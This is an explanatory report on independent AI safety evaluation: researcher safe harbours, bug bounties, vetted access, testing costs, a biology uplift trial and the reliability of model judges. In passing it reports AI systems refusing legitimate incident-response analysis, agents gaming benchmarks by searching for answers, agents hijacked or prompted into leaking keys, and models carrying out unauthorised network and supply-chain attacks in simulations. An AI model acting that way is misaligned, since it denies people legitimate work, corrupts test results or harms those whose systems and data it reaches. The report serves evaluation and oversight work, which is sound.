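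A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend a researcher's account. This is harder to provide, because a filter that flags a question about poisons cannot identify who is asking or why. The paper suggests letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers and give them access keys. Each key would be traceable to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, a researcher could register her plan in advance, including the sensitive topics and the dates. If the company's systems flagged her account, staff would compare her activity with the plan. Ideally, an independent reviewer would hear any appeal within a set time, such as 30 days.

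The second version could well exclude an independent artist like Southen, because one of its criteria is affiliation with a recognised research institution. The case for trusting researchers first and checking later has also weakened since 2024, when the paper's examples were models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, because a mistaken approval is more dangerous when the model can break into well-defended networks. This affects the technical safe harbour much more than the legal one, since a promise not to sue leaves every filter in place.

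Later proposals keep the same basic idea. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to be protected from both lawsuits and suspensions, provided they disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. They point out that companies could do most of this without legislation, by publishing explicit permission to test and promising not to retaliate. Davidson and colleagues propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Someone with an ordinary account has to accept the terms as they are, but an evaluator who signs an agreement with the developer can negotiate her own protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a clause that lists the protected activities and says when protection ends.

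### How the companies compare

In February 2025, several of the same authors wrote in the Stanford HAI brief that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. The table combines the usage policies of late 2026 with the comparisons by Longpre and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues. The entries for Meta date from 2024 and are the most likely to be out of date.

| Company | Rule on adversarial testing | Safe harbour | Appeals |
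|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans unsolicited safety testing and circumventing safeguards (2026); grants exceptions case by case | Covers research on model behaviour if the tester follows the bounty rules (2025) | Yes (2026) |
| Anthropic | Bans jailbreaking without prior authorisation (2026) | Security research only, at Anthropic's sole discretion (2024) | Yes (2025) |
| Google | Bans platform abuse in broad terms (2025) | None (2024) | None found (2024) |
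| Meta | Bans bypassing safety guardrails (2024) | Security and privacy flaws only, at Meta's sole discretion (2024) | None found (2024) |
| xAI | Bans platform abuse; disputes go to Texas (2025) | Neither study examined this | Neither study examined this |

OpenAI's position is the most favourable on paper and also the most confusing. As of November 2025, the rules of its security bounty offered a safe harbour for "model issues research", which includes jailbreaks, and took precedence over other agreements where they conflicted. A researcher could argue that these rules protect her from the ban on unsolicited safety testing, but she would be relying on her own reading of two conflicting documents. When Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI in 2024 to ask about research exemptions, they got no reply.

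To qualify for the protection, a tester must also use only her own accounts, report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days. That wait is reasonable for a flaw that engineers can repair, but it makes less sense for a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, because the public waits without getting a safer product.

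### Which flaws earn a reward

Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI has run one for security flaws since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most rewards ranged from $200 to $6,500, and the maximum was $20,000. Jailbreaks did not qualify. OpenAI explained that problems with model behaviour are rarely discrete bugs that someone can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a separate form, without payment. It may still reward academic work on model safety "in some very limited cases".

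In March 2026, OpenAI launched a second bounty for safety and abuse, which mainly covers agents. A researcher can report text that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak private information, or an agent that takes forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. The programme also pays for reports of leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning and of ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. However, OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on a particular harm, such as biological risk, and researchers can apply to join. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

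OpenAI counts a hijacking attack only if it works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that would be dangerous in practice. If an attack works one time in ten and a criminal tries it on 20 people, he has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

The bounties therefore favour flaws with an identifiable victim and a patch. Suppose our researcher found that the chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice in Zulu than in English. She would have no exploit to demonstrate and no single faulty line of code to point to, so she would probably fill in the form. Anthropic similarly offers users an email address and a feedback button for reporting harmful or biased outputs. Brundage and colleagues want companies to create channels for reporting a much wider range of harms.

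### Vetted access

Developers have begun to relax safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. This practice is most developed in cybersecurity, where an authorised test can look exactly like an attack. In its account of the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic said the two differ in who is doing the work and with what authority. It expected to block penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission), red teaming and bug-bounty work on that model until it could limit access to "known good actors".

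Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers, all of which include the company's Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
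| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An independent researcher can get the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme by proving her identity, describing her work and meeting some security requirements. She can't get the next tier, however skilled she is, but a small testing firm can if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can show recent work for a client. Universities can apply to the programme as organisations, but an academic group may struggle to qualify for Red Team Access because Anthropic's list of evidence describes company and government red teams and commercial testing firms. Anthropic also bars access from countries outside its supported regions.

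The programme lets people use Claude to test other systems, but doesn't give them permission to attack Claude itself. The usage policy "still applies in full", so jailbreaking the model requires separate authorisation, and the filters on biology stay in place. A verified researcher can learn more than an ordinary customer about how well the model writes exploits, but has no more freedom to study how well its safeguards work. Anthropic also retains participants' data by default to monitor for misuse, which some researchers may not want if they are studying Anthropic.

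OpenAI's usage policies allow case-by-case exceptions. The company considers the partner's identity, planned use and safeguards, and any permission covers only the approved use.

Some screening seems justified when a model can attack real networks, but it lets a company choose who may examine its product. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees helped them get into its access programmes, and said that outsiders without connections might never hear back. Anthropic's programme does better on this point because it publishes its criteria and target times, and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. This meets some of the requests in their 2024 paper, but not the one for independent review.

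### Open-weight models as a substitute

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own hardware has no account to lose. Nobody can change the model during her study, and she can retrain it or inspect its internal activity, which few outsiders can do with a closed model. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that independent red teaming was concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which was popular partly because researchers could download it. A licence may still impose conditions, as Llama 2's licence did by ending a user's rights if she used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

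Hugging Face's staff had to make this substitution in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems. They wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that they first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, which also avoided sending sensitive evidence to another company. GLM 5.2 was an adequate replacement because the investigators could use any capable model, whereas an evaluator usually needs to test a particular one.

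How well an open model substitutes for a closed one depends on what the tester wants to learn. It may work well for finding out what AI can do for a criminal. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a dangerous ability in today's closed models may soon be available to anyone with the hardware. But that lag is an overall estimate and could be longer for a particular skill such as hacking. Open models also deserve testing for their own sake, since nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

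Testing an open model reveals much less about whether a closed product is safe than about the open model itself. ChatGPT combines a separately trained model with hidden instructions, filters, tools and a system for banning users, and a test of GLM 5.2 covers none of these. Evidence that GLM 5.2 lies under pressure would not show that another company's model does too. An attack developed on an open model may also work on a closed one, but a tester can only find out by trying it on the closed model, which the terms of an ordinary account forbid.

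## How much money, computing and expertise does an evaluation need?

A researcher who has permission to attack a model still has to pay for the attack. The provider charges for the text the model reads and writes. Someone has to build and test the tasks, and often find people to attempt them so that the model's results can be compared with theirs. Only a specialist can judge some answers, and an evaluator who borrows an unreleased model has to protect it from theft.

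### Paying for the model

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses data from the same leaderboard, puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at about $800.

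These prices are for ordinary benchmarks. Adversarial evaluators also pay for failed attacks, repeats of successful ones, and usually a second model to generate the attacks, so they should treat $1.84 as a minimum for agent tests.

Whether testing gets cheaper over time depends on which model an evaluator wants to test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token counts with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 each year. The total cost can rise while the price per token falls because newer models write far more text before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the bill still rises tenfold. The estimate of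 three to 18 is rough, since only five to seven models per benchmark set a record in the data. The rising cost matters more for most adversarial work because new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the best models. An evaluator who waits a year for the price to fall will be testing a model that the public has already used for a year.

Long tasks cost the most. METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, in a contest where human volunteers had already made 82 improvements. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

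### Building tasks and finding people to attempt them

Before Kapoor and colleagues built a common harness, setting up even a finished benchmark could take a person-week, and running the tests one after another could take weeks more. The harness cut both to hours. They still wasted money on expensive runs of an airline customer-service test before discovering that leaked data had invalidated one agent's results.

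To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and hard tasks are scarcer than easy ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR could write harder tasks, but it would need skilled people to spend days on each one. In the speed contest, it priced human labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, one human attempt at a 16-hour task costs $2,400, and three attempts at each of 30 such tasks cost $216,000, excluding the cost of running any model.

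Cheaper human comparisons give less reliable results. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human times come from a tiny, biased sample of its own peers. If he is right, the hours on METR's chart could be far off. The models' ranking should be less affected, because they all face the same tasks. For the speed contest, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain, but METR calls the figure very uncertain.

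Human comparisons also go out of date. METR has been studying how much AI speeds up software developers, many of whom now run several agents on different tasks at once. That makes it hard to say how long any one task took, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) announces changes to the study.

### How many clean runs are enough?

The retailer in the opening example needed about 3,000 conversations without a leak. The same arithmetic applies to any test for rare failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, the exact calculation gives 2,995 clean runs.

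The table shows what this costs at four prices. The $20 and $300 prices are illustrative, and the other two come from the leaderboard's average and METR's spending limit in the speed contest.

| Price per run | Cost of 3,000 runs | Clean runs that $40,000 buys | 95% upper bound from those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.84 (leaderboard average) | About $5,500 | About 21,700 | 0.014% |
| $20 (illustration) | $60,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
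| $300 (illustration) | $900,000 | 133 | 2.2% |
| $10,000 (METR's limit) | $30 million | 4 | 53% |

Showing that a model can do something dangerous takes far fewer runs than showing that it almost never will. UK AISI needed only 12 runs to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over its simulated company network. Had the model failed in all 12, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs with no successes, or about 4,700 if she decides in advance to allow one.

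Evaluating more complicated systems takes more runs. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance at each step. An evaluator has to sample across all these sources or limit their claims to the set-up they tested.

### Why a searching attacker breaks the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each run is an independent draw from the same mix of inputs. An adversarial evaluator adapts her runs as she goes, so they are related. Suppose her 3,000 runs consist of 30 ideas with 100 variations on each. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, she has 30 pieces of evidence, and the upper bound is about 10% of ideas instead of 0.1% of runs. Real tests probably fall between this case and full independence.

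A real attacker also doesn't choose inputs at random. A phrase may defeat the model every time but be so unusual that 3,000 random runs miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it in every conversation and share it with others. His success rate could be close to 100% even though the evaluator correctly measured a rate below 0.1% for her own mix of inputs.

An evaluator can get around this by counting whole break-in attempts, each by a different person. She could give 30 testers the same amount of time and stop them from sharing ideas. If none succeeds, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of similar testers would. That figure applies to the attackers she is worried about only if they resemble her testers.

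Expert red-teaming is also expensive. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $18,000 per tester, or $540,000 for 30 testers. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 testers would take 3,000 testers and cost $54 million, and finding that many qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money. A red-teaming report can state what the testers tried and for how long, but it can rarely support a claim that the failure rate against determined attackers is very low.

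### A trial in a biology laboratory

Testing whether a chatbot would help a beginner make a virus takes volunteers, specialists and a laboratory. A benchmark can measure how well a model answers a virologist's questions, but not whether a novice could follow the answers at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

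The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second-lowest of four levels. An ethics board approved the protocol, and experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design. An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled them before assessment so that the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. They were paid by the hour, and at a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay would total about $450,000, excluding staff, equipment and materials.

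The primary outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so language models could have greatly reduced or greatly increased the success rate.

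Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). The group with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that access to models increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the 95% credible interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

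So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size formula suggests that a trial would need 500 to 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial is decent evidence against a very large average effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter for security.

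Expert estimates would have been much cheaper, but wrong. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Both predictions were too high, and the primary outcome did not show the benefit they expected.

Newer models came out while the trial was still running. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, and point to newer systems designed for biology that make fewer errors. A smaller trial might finish sooner, but its results would be even less certain.

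### Keeping borrowed models safe

Evaluators with privileged access also have to pay for security. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. Its staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the people evaluating the model can see its output. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls.

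These precautions did not prevent a theft. In March 2026, a METR researcher put a web application online with a bug that silently disabled its login. An attacker found the site and prompted an agent there to reveal its API key, the credential that gives a program access to a model. According to METR (2026), the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, 15 times the leaderboard's bill. The key worked only for public models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so spending had no natural limit. METR's staff did not notice the theft at first because they were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages.

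In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website exposed unpublished data, which accidentally included some from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer.

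METR has professional security advisers and still made mistakes that could have been serious, which makes developers' caution about access easier to understand. A university department that wanted a version of a model without safeguards would need comparable protection, and few research grants would cover a security team.

### Who has the people and the money?

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it lacks people more than money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview she gave to Business Insider, reports that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggles to recruit. METR had 35 staff at the time, and Barnes would like a team several times larger.

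The developers compete for the same specialists. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai made the estimate from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said it was too low, but gave no figures of their own. Even by this estimate, the four companies together have more than ten times as many safety staff as METR has employees. Hiring from the developers can also create a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees may still own shares in a company they assess, and often can't sell them for some time.

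METR's funding has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC (2026). On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

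Most of this money comes from philanthropy. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED that committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). METR used its share to study autonomous agents, while RAND focused on misuse. Later donors to METR include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. METR has $71 million in commitments but still depends on the companies it assesses for free tokens, which would otherwise be very expensive.

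The commercial evaluator Vals AI gets money from investors and from the model developers whose products it tests. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, according to Inc. Russia. CNBC reports that Vals has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. Its founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares developers paying for tests to students paying to take a university entrance exam. The comparison is fair up to a point, but developers, unlike students, can switch to a more lenient examiner. Vals mainly tests how well models do professional work in fields such as law and finance, so only part of its money goes towards finding hazards.

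Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is money. He seems to contradict Barnes, but both are probably right about different evaluators. METR is famous enough to attract donors and now needs people, while a less well-known group may have enough staff but no donors. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

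### What can a university group still afford?

Some kinds of test are more affordable than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They say that independent academic benchmarking has become prohibitively expensive, and that this has encouraged the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis. At $800 per agent, a $40,000 grant would pay to run 50 agents on the eight benchmarks, and a group can use the leaderboard's open-source harness instead of building its own. The grant would not cover salaries, though, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has more than 30 authors.

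Short conversations with a model are very cheap. At the 2025 price of Claude Opus 4.1, an exchange with 1,000 tokens in each direction cost nine cents, so 3,000 exchanges would have cost $270. If the questions are meant to defeat safeguards, the developer's terms may be a bigger obstacle than the price, but a group can run the same tests on an open-weight model. Using a model to grade responses can also reduce costs, although its grades need checking.

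Some useful work requires no new agent runs. Kapoor and colleagues published their agents' logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens. They used a language model to help search the logs, and found agents that searched online for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Another group could search the same logs for other kinds of misbehaviour.

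Universities are also well placed to contribute to human studies, because many have laboratories, ethics boards and specialists in subjects that AI evaluators know little about. Few could pay for a 500-participant trial by themselves, but they could run one site of a larger study or test a narrower skill.

A modest budget is usually enough to find common failures. In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 6.3% of runs. An evaluator would need only 46 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that common at least once. At an illustrative $300 a run, that would cost $13,800. A university group could raise that much, but it would have more trouble getting access to the model with its cyber classifiers turned off.

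## How reliable are tests graded with rubrics that a model wrote?

Grading 3,000 transcripts by hand takes about 150 hours, so evaluators often give the work to a model judge, and some now have a model write the rubric too. This works fairly well for common, obvious failures in short conversations, but much less well for rare failures, attacks that produce strange text, and subjects where only a specialist knows what to look for.

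Grading can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the retailer's agent confirms a caller's guess at a customer's address. If the rubric mentions only addresses that the agent volunteers, the judge has no criterion for counting the leak. If the rubric does cover confirmations, the judge may still miss one in the fourteenth message. And if the judge and the agent are similar models, both may fail to recognize a confirmation as a disclosure. A better rubric would fix the first problem, and a more careful judge would fix the second. The third can persist despite both changes, because a similar model with the same blind spot may also have written the rubric.

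### From prompt to verdict

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team mostly from the Chinese technology company Tencent built DiagSafe, a safety benchmark with 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English. A model first merged 204 provisions from public guidelines in the EU, the US, China and elsewhere into 84 kinds of harm. It wrote a specification for each, setting out what an answer may and may not contain, and safety staff revised the drafts. Another model then wrote the prompts.

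Tencent's model Hy3 drafted a separate rubric for every prompt from the prompt and the specification, without seeing any answers. Each rubric has four to six yes/no questions about safety, each covering a single risk with at least two exemptions, such as a refusal or general safety education. Eight further questions, the same for every prompt, measure usefulness, so a model can't get full marks by refusing everything.

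In one prompt, spread over three messages, a supposed public relations team wants to bring down a public figure. The judge decides whether the answer explains how to invent accusations, quote someone out of context, organise paid commenters or fake evidence, including under cover of role play. An answer that describes these tactics for media literacy, without usable steps, is exempt.

In a second pass, a model checks the draft against an eight-point list and rewrites whatever fails. Two of the checks are that each question covers only one risk and that the rubric omits no key risk. The judge, again Hy3, then answers every question about the tested model's output and quotes its evidence. The output counts as unsafe if any answer is "yes" and no exemption applies.

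To check the verdicts, three experts independently labelled 236 outputs without seeing the rubrics or the judge's answers. All three agreed on 97.9% of the outputs. Li and colleagues took the majority label as correct and compared three ways of instructing a judge:

| Judge | Generic prompt | Specification of the harm | Rubric for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
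| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |

With rubrics, Hy3 made 11 errors instead of 30. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for Hy3's agreement is roughly 92% to 97%. But all three judges improved by at least five percentage points. Giving the judge the specification alone made little difference.

Some of the gain may come from the judge writing out its reasoning rather than from the rubrics themselves. Under the generic and specification prompts, the judge had to reply with a single word, whereas under the rubric it had to record evidence and reasoning for every question. Models often judge better when they write out their reasoning. A fairer comparison would also let the judge write out its reasoning under the generic prompt.

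### Rubrics by experts and audits without checklists

Other benchmarks use rubrics written with human experts. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write the criteria for grading conversations about health. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research, using rubrics developed with the papers' authors. A physician can add a criterion that a general model would miss, such as checking for a drug interaction that the patient never mentioned. But a model still applies the criteria in both benchmarks, so expert rubrics reduce omissions without preventing grading mistakes.

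Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom automate more of the test and rely less on detailed checklists. In Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction, a model acts as the auditor in a long conversation with the tested model, and a judge scores the transcript on a general list of concerns such as deception. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and scores how strongly it appears. This approach suits open-ended conversations, which are too unpredictable for a detailed rubric written in advance. But a broad criterion such as "deception" leaves more to the judge's interpretation than a question about one specific act.

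### When the rubric leaves something out

Three annotators reviewed 252 of DiagSafe's rubrics and found 251 of them reasonable. This is good evidence that the rubrics are clear and consistent, but weaker evidence that they are complete. The annotators read each finished rubric alongside the specification, which makes it easier to notice a badly worded question than a missing one. They had experience in AI safety evaluation, but the 84 kinds of harm range from child grooming to radiological weapons, and three people can't be specialists in all of them.

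The human labels on the 236 outputs have a related weakness, because the annotators worked from the same specifications as the rubric writer. A harm missing from a specification could be missing from both the rubric and the human labels without lowering the 95.3% agreement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that model-written specifications may not cover rare, emerging or highly local harms.

An answer can also contain a harm that the prompt did not ask for. If the answer to the public relations prompt suggested publishing the target's home address, none of the five safety questions would clearly cover that suggestion. DiagSafe has a separate category for such disclosures, but the judge grades each answer using only that prompt's rubric.

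*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics by having a model try to write responses that score highly on a criterion but defeat its purpose. A judge scores each response out of ten, and a third model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the response violates the criterion's purpose. An attempt succeeds if the response scores at least seven and the third model confirms the violation. The paper's example of a weak rubric rewards answers that are helpful, factual and clear. A fluent reply could score well on it while inventing a 60-day return period for a shop that allows 30 days.

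Roy and colleagues made 500 attempts per criterion. 46.4% of attempts succeeded for the rubrics that their own method distilled from people's preferences between answers. They then had a model edit the criteria, for example by stating what not to reward, capping the score in certain cases, or replacing vague terms with things a judge can observe. After these edits, the success rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement between judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). More aggressive editing cut the success rate to 29.9% but lowered agreement to 0.488.

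These figures are approximate, because people who checked the violations that the third model had confirmed agreed with 72.7% of them. The rubrics also capture general preferences, and Roy and colleagues say that their method is not meant for safety rules that should override preferences. The attack would still be a useful addition to DiagSafe's second pass. A model could try to write a harmful answer that triggers none of the safety questions, and a specialist could review the successful attempts instead of reading thousands of rubrics.

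*PReMISE* also gives a reason not to rely on agreement between judges. Of the nine sets of rubrics it compared, Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement but was the hardest to fool. That may be partly because few of its criteria applied to any given prompt (about 3% in one dataset).

### When the judge misapplies a criterion

Researchers can study mistakes in grading separately from mistakes in the criteria by starting with criteria that people wrote. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected such criteria for research reports and coding tasks, and discarded about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They tested 18 models as judges on their benchmark, RuVerBench, which contains 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, each with a human label for whether the output meets the criterion.

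The scores are balanced accuracies, which average a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. A judge that always gives the more common answer therefore scores only 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding-agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
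| Best open-weight judge (Kimi K2.6) | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Weakest judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges did about as well as the human annotators. Peng and colleagues measured the annotators' labels against a final version that settled the annotators' disagreements. The result is encouraging, but removing the ambiguous criteria made the task easier than it would be in practice.

The judges made two typical mistakes. They accepted partial evidence as satisfying the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion did not contain. In a simplified example of the first mistake, the criterion is that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. A user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses but cites the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passes the answer because the assistant kept the key secret, even though it revealed the rule.

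Small choices in the set-up changed the results. Telling judges to be strict raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on coding transcripts by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Asking about four or five criteria at once saved money, but it made every tested judge less accurate on coding transcripts, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. DiagSafe puts all its questions into one call, which is probably fine for short conversations. An evaluator adapting its design to long agent transcripts would probably need a separate call for each question, at several times the cost.

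Errors on individual questions also add up. If a judge wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions and the errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of safe outputs when using a five-question rubric. A longer rubric is less likely to omit a criterion but gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

### When judges share a blind spot

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four specialised safety judges had near-chance accuracy on a sample of difficult cases from jailbreak attacks. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using four attack methods and plain repeated requests. They collected 6,642 human labels, 2,370 of their own and 4,272 from hired labellers. The cases were difficult because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The result therefore does not show how accurately the four judges grade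 ordinary outputs.

For several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. Averaging their scores did not correct these errors.

Newer general-purpose models seem to share fewer errors when they have explicit criteria. In RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding transcripts. A panel of models from different developers should therefore catch some mistakes that a single judge would miss. Asking the same model repeatedly helps less. Peng and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the first three to five votes, because further votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

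It is less clear whether a judge misses the failures of models that resemble it. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both the tested models and the judges, so each model graded some of its own answers, but 15 conversations were too few to measure any bias. In DiagSafe's supplementary results, Hy3 grades Hy4-Preview, a newer Tencent model, and rates 11.9% of its answers unsafe, the second-lowest rate among five recent models. That rate may be accurate, but it would be more convincing if another developer's model had graded the answers.

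Li and colleagues compared Hy3 as a judge with models from two other companies on their main results, and each pair of judges agreed on 93% to 95% of verdicts. But all three used rubrics that Hy3 had written, so their agreement can't show whether Hy3 left out a criterion.

### How a 2% failure rate becomes 6.5%

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of safe outputs that it passes. Suppose a model fails in 2% of 10,000 conversations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

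| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe conversations | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

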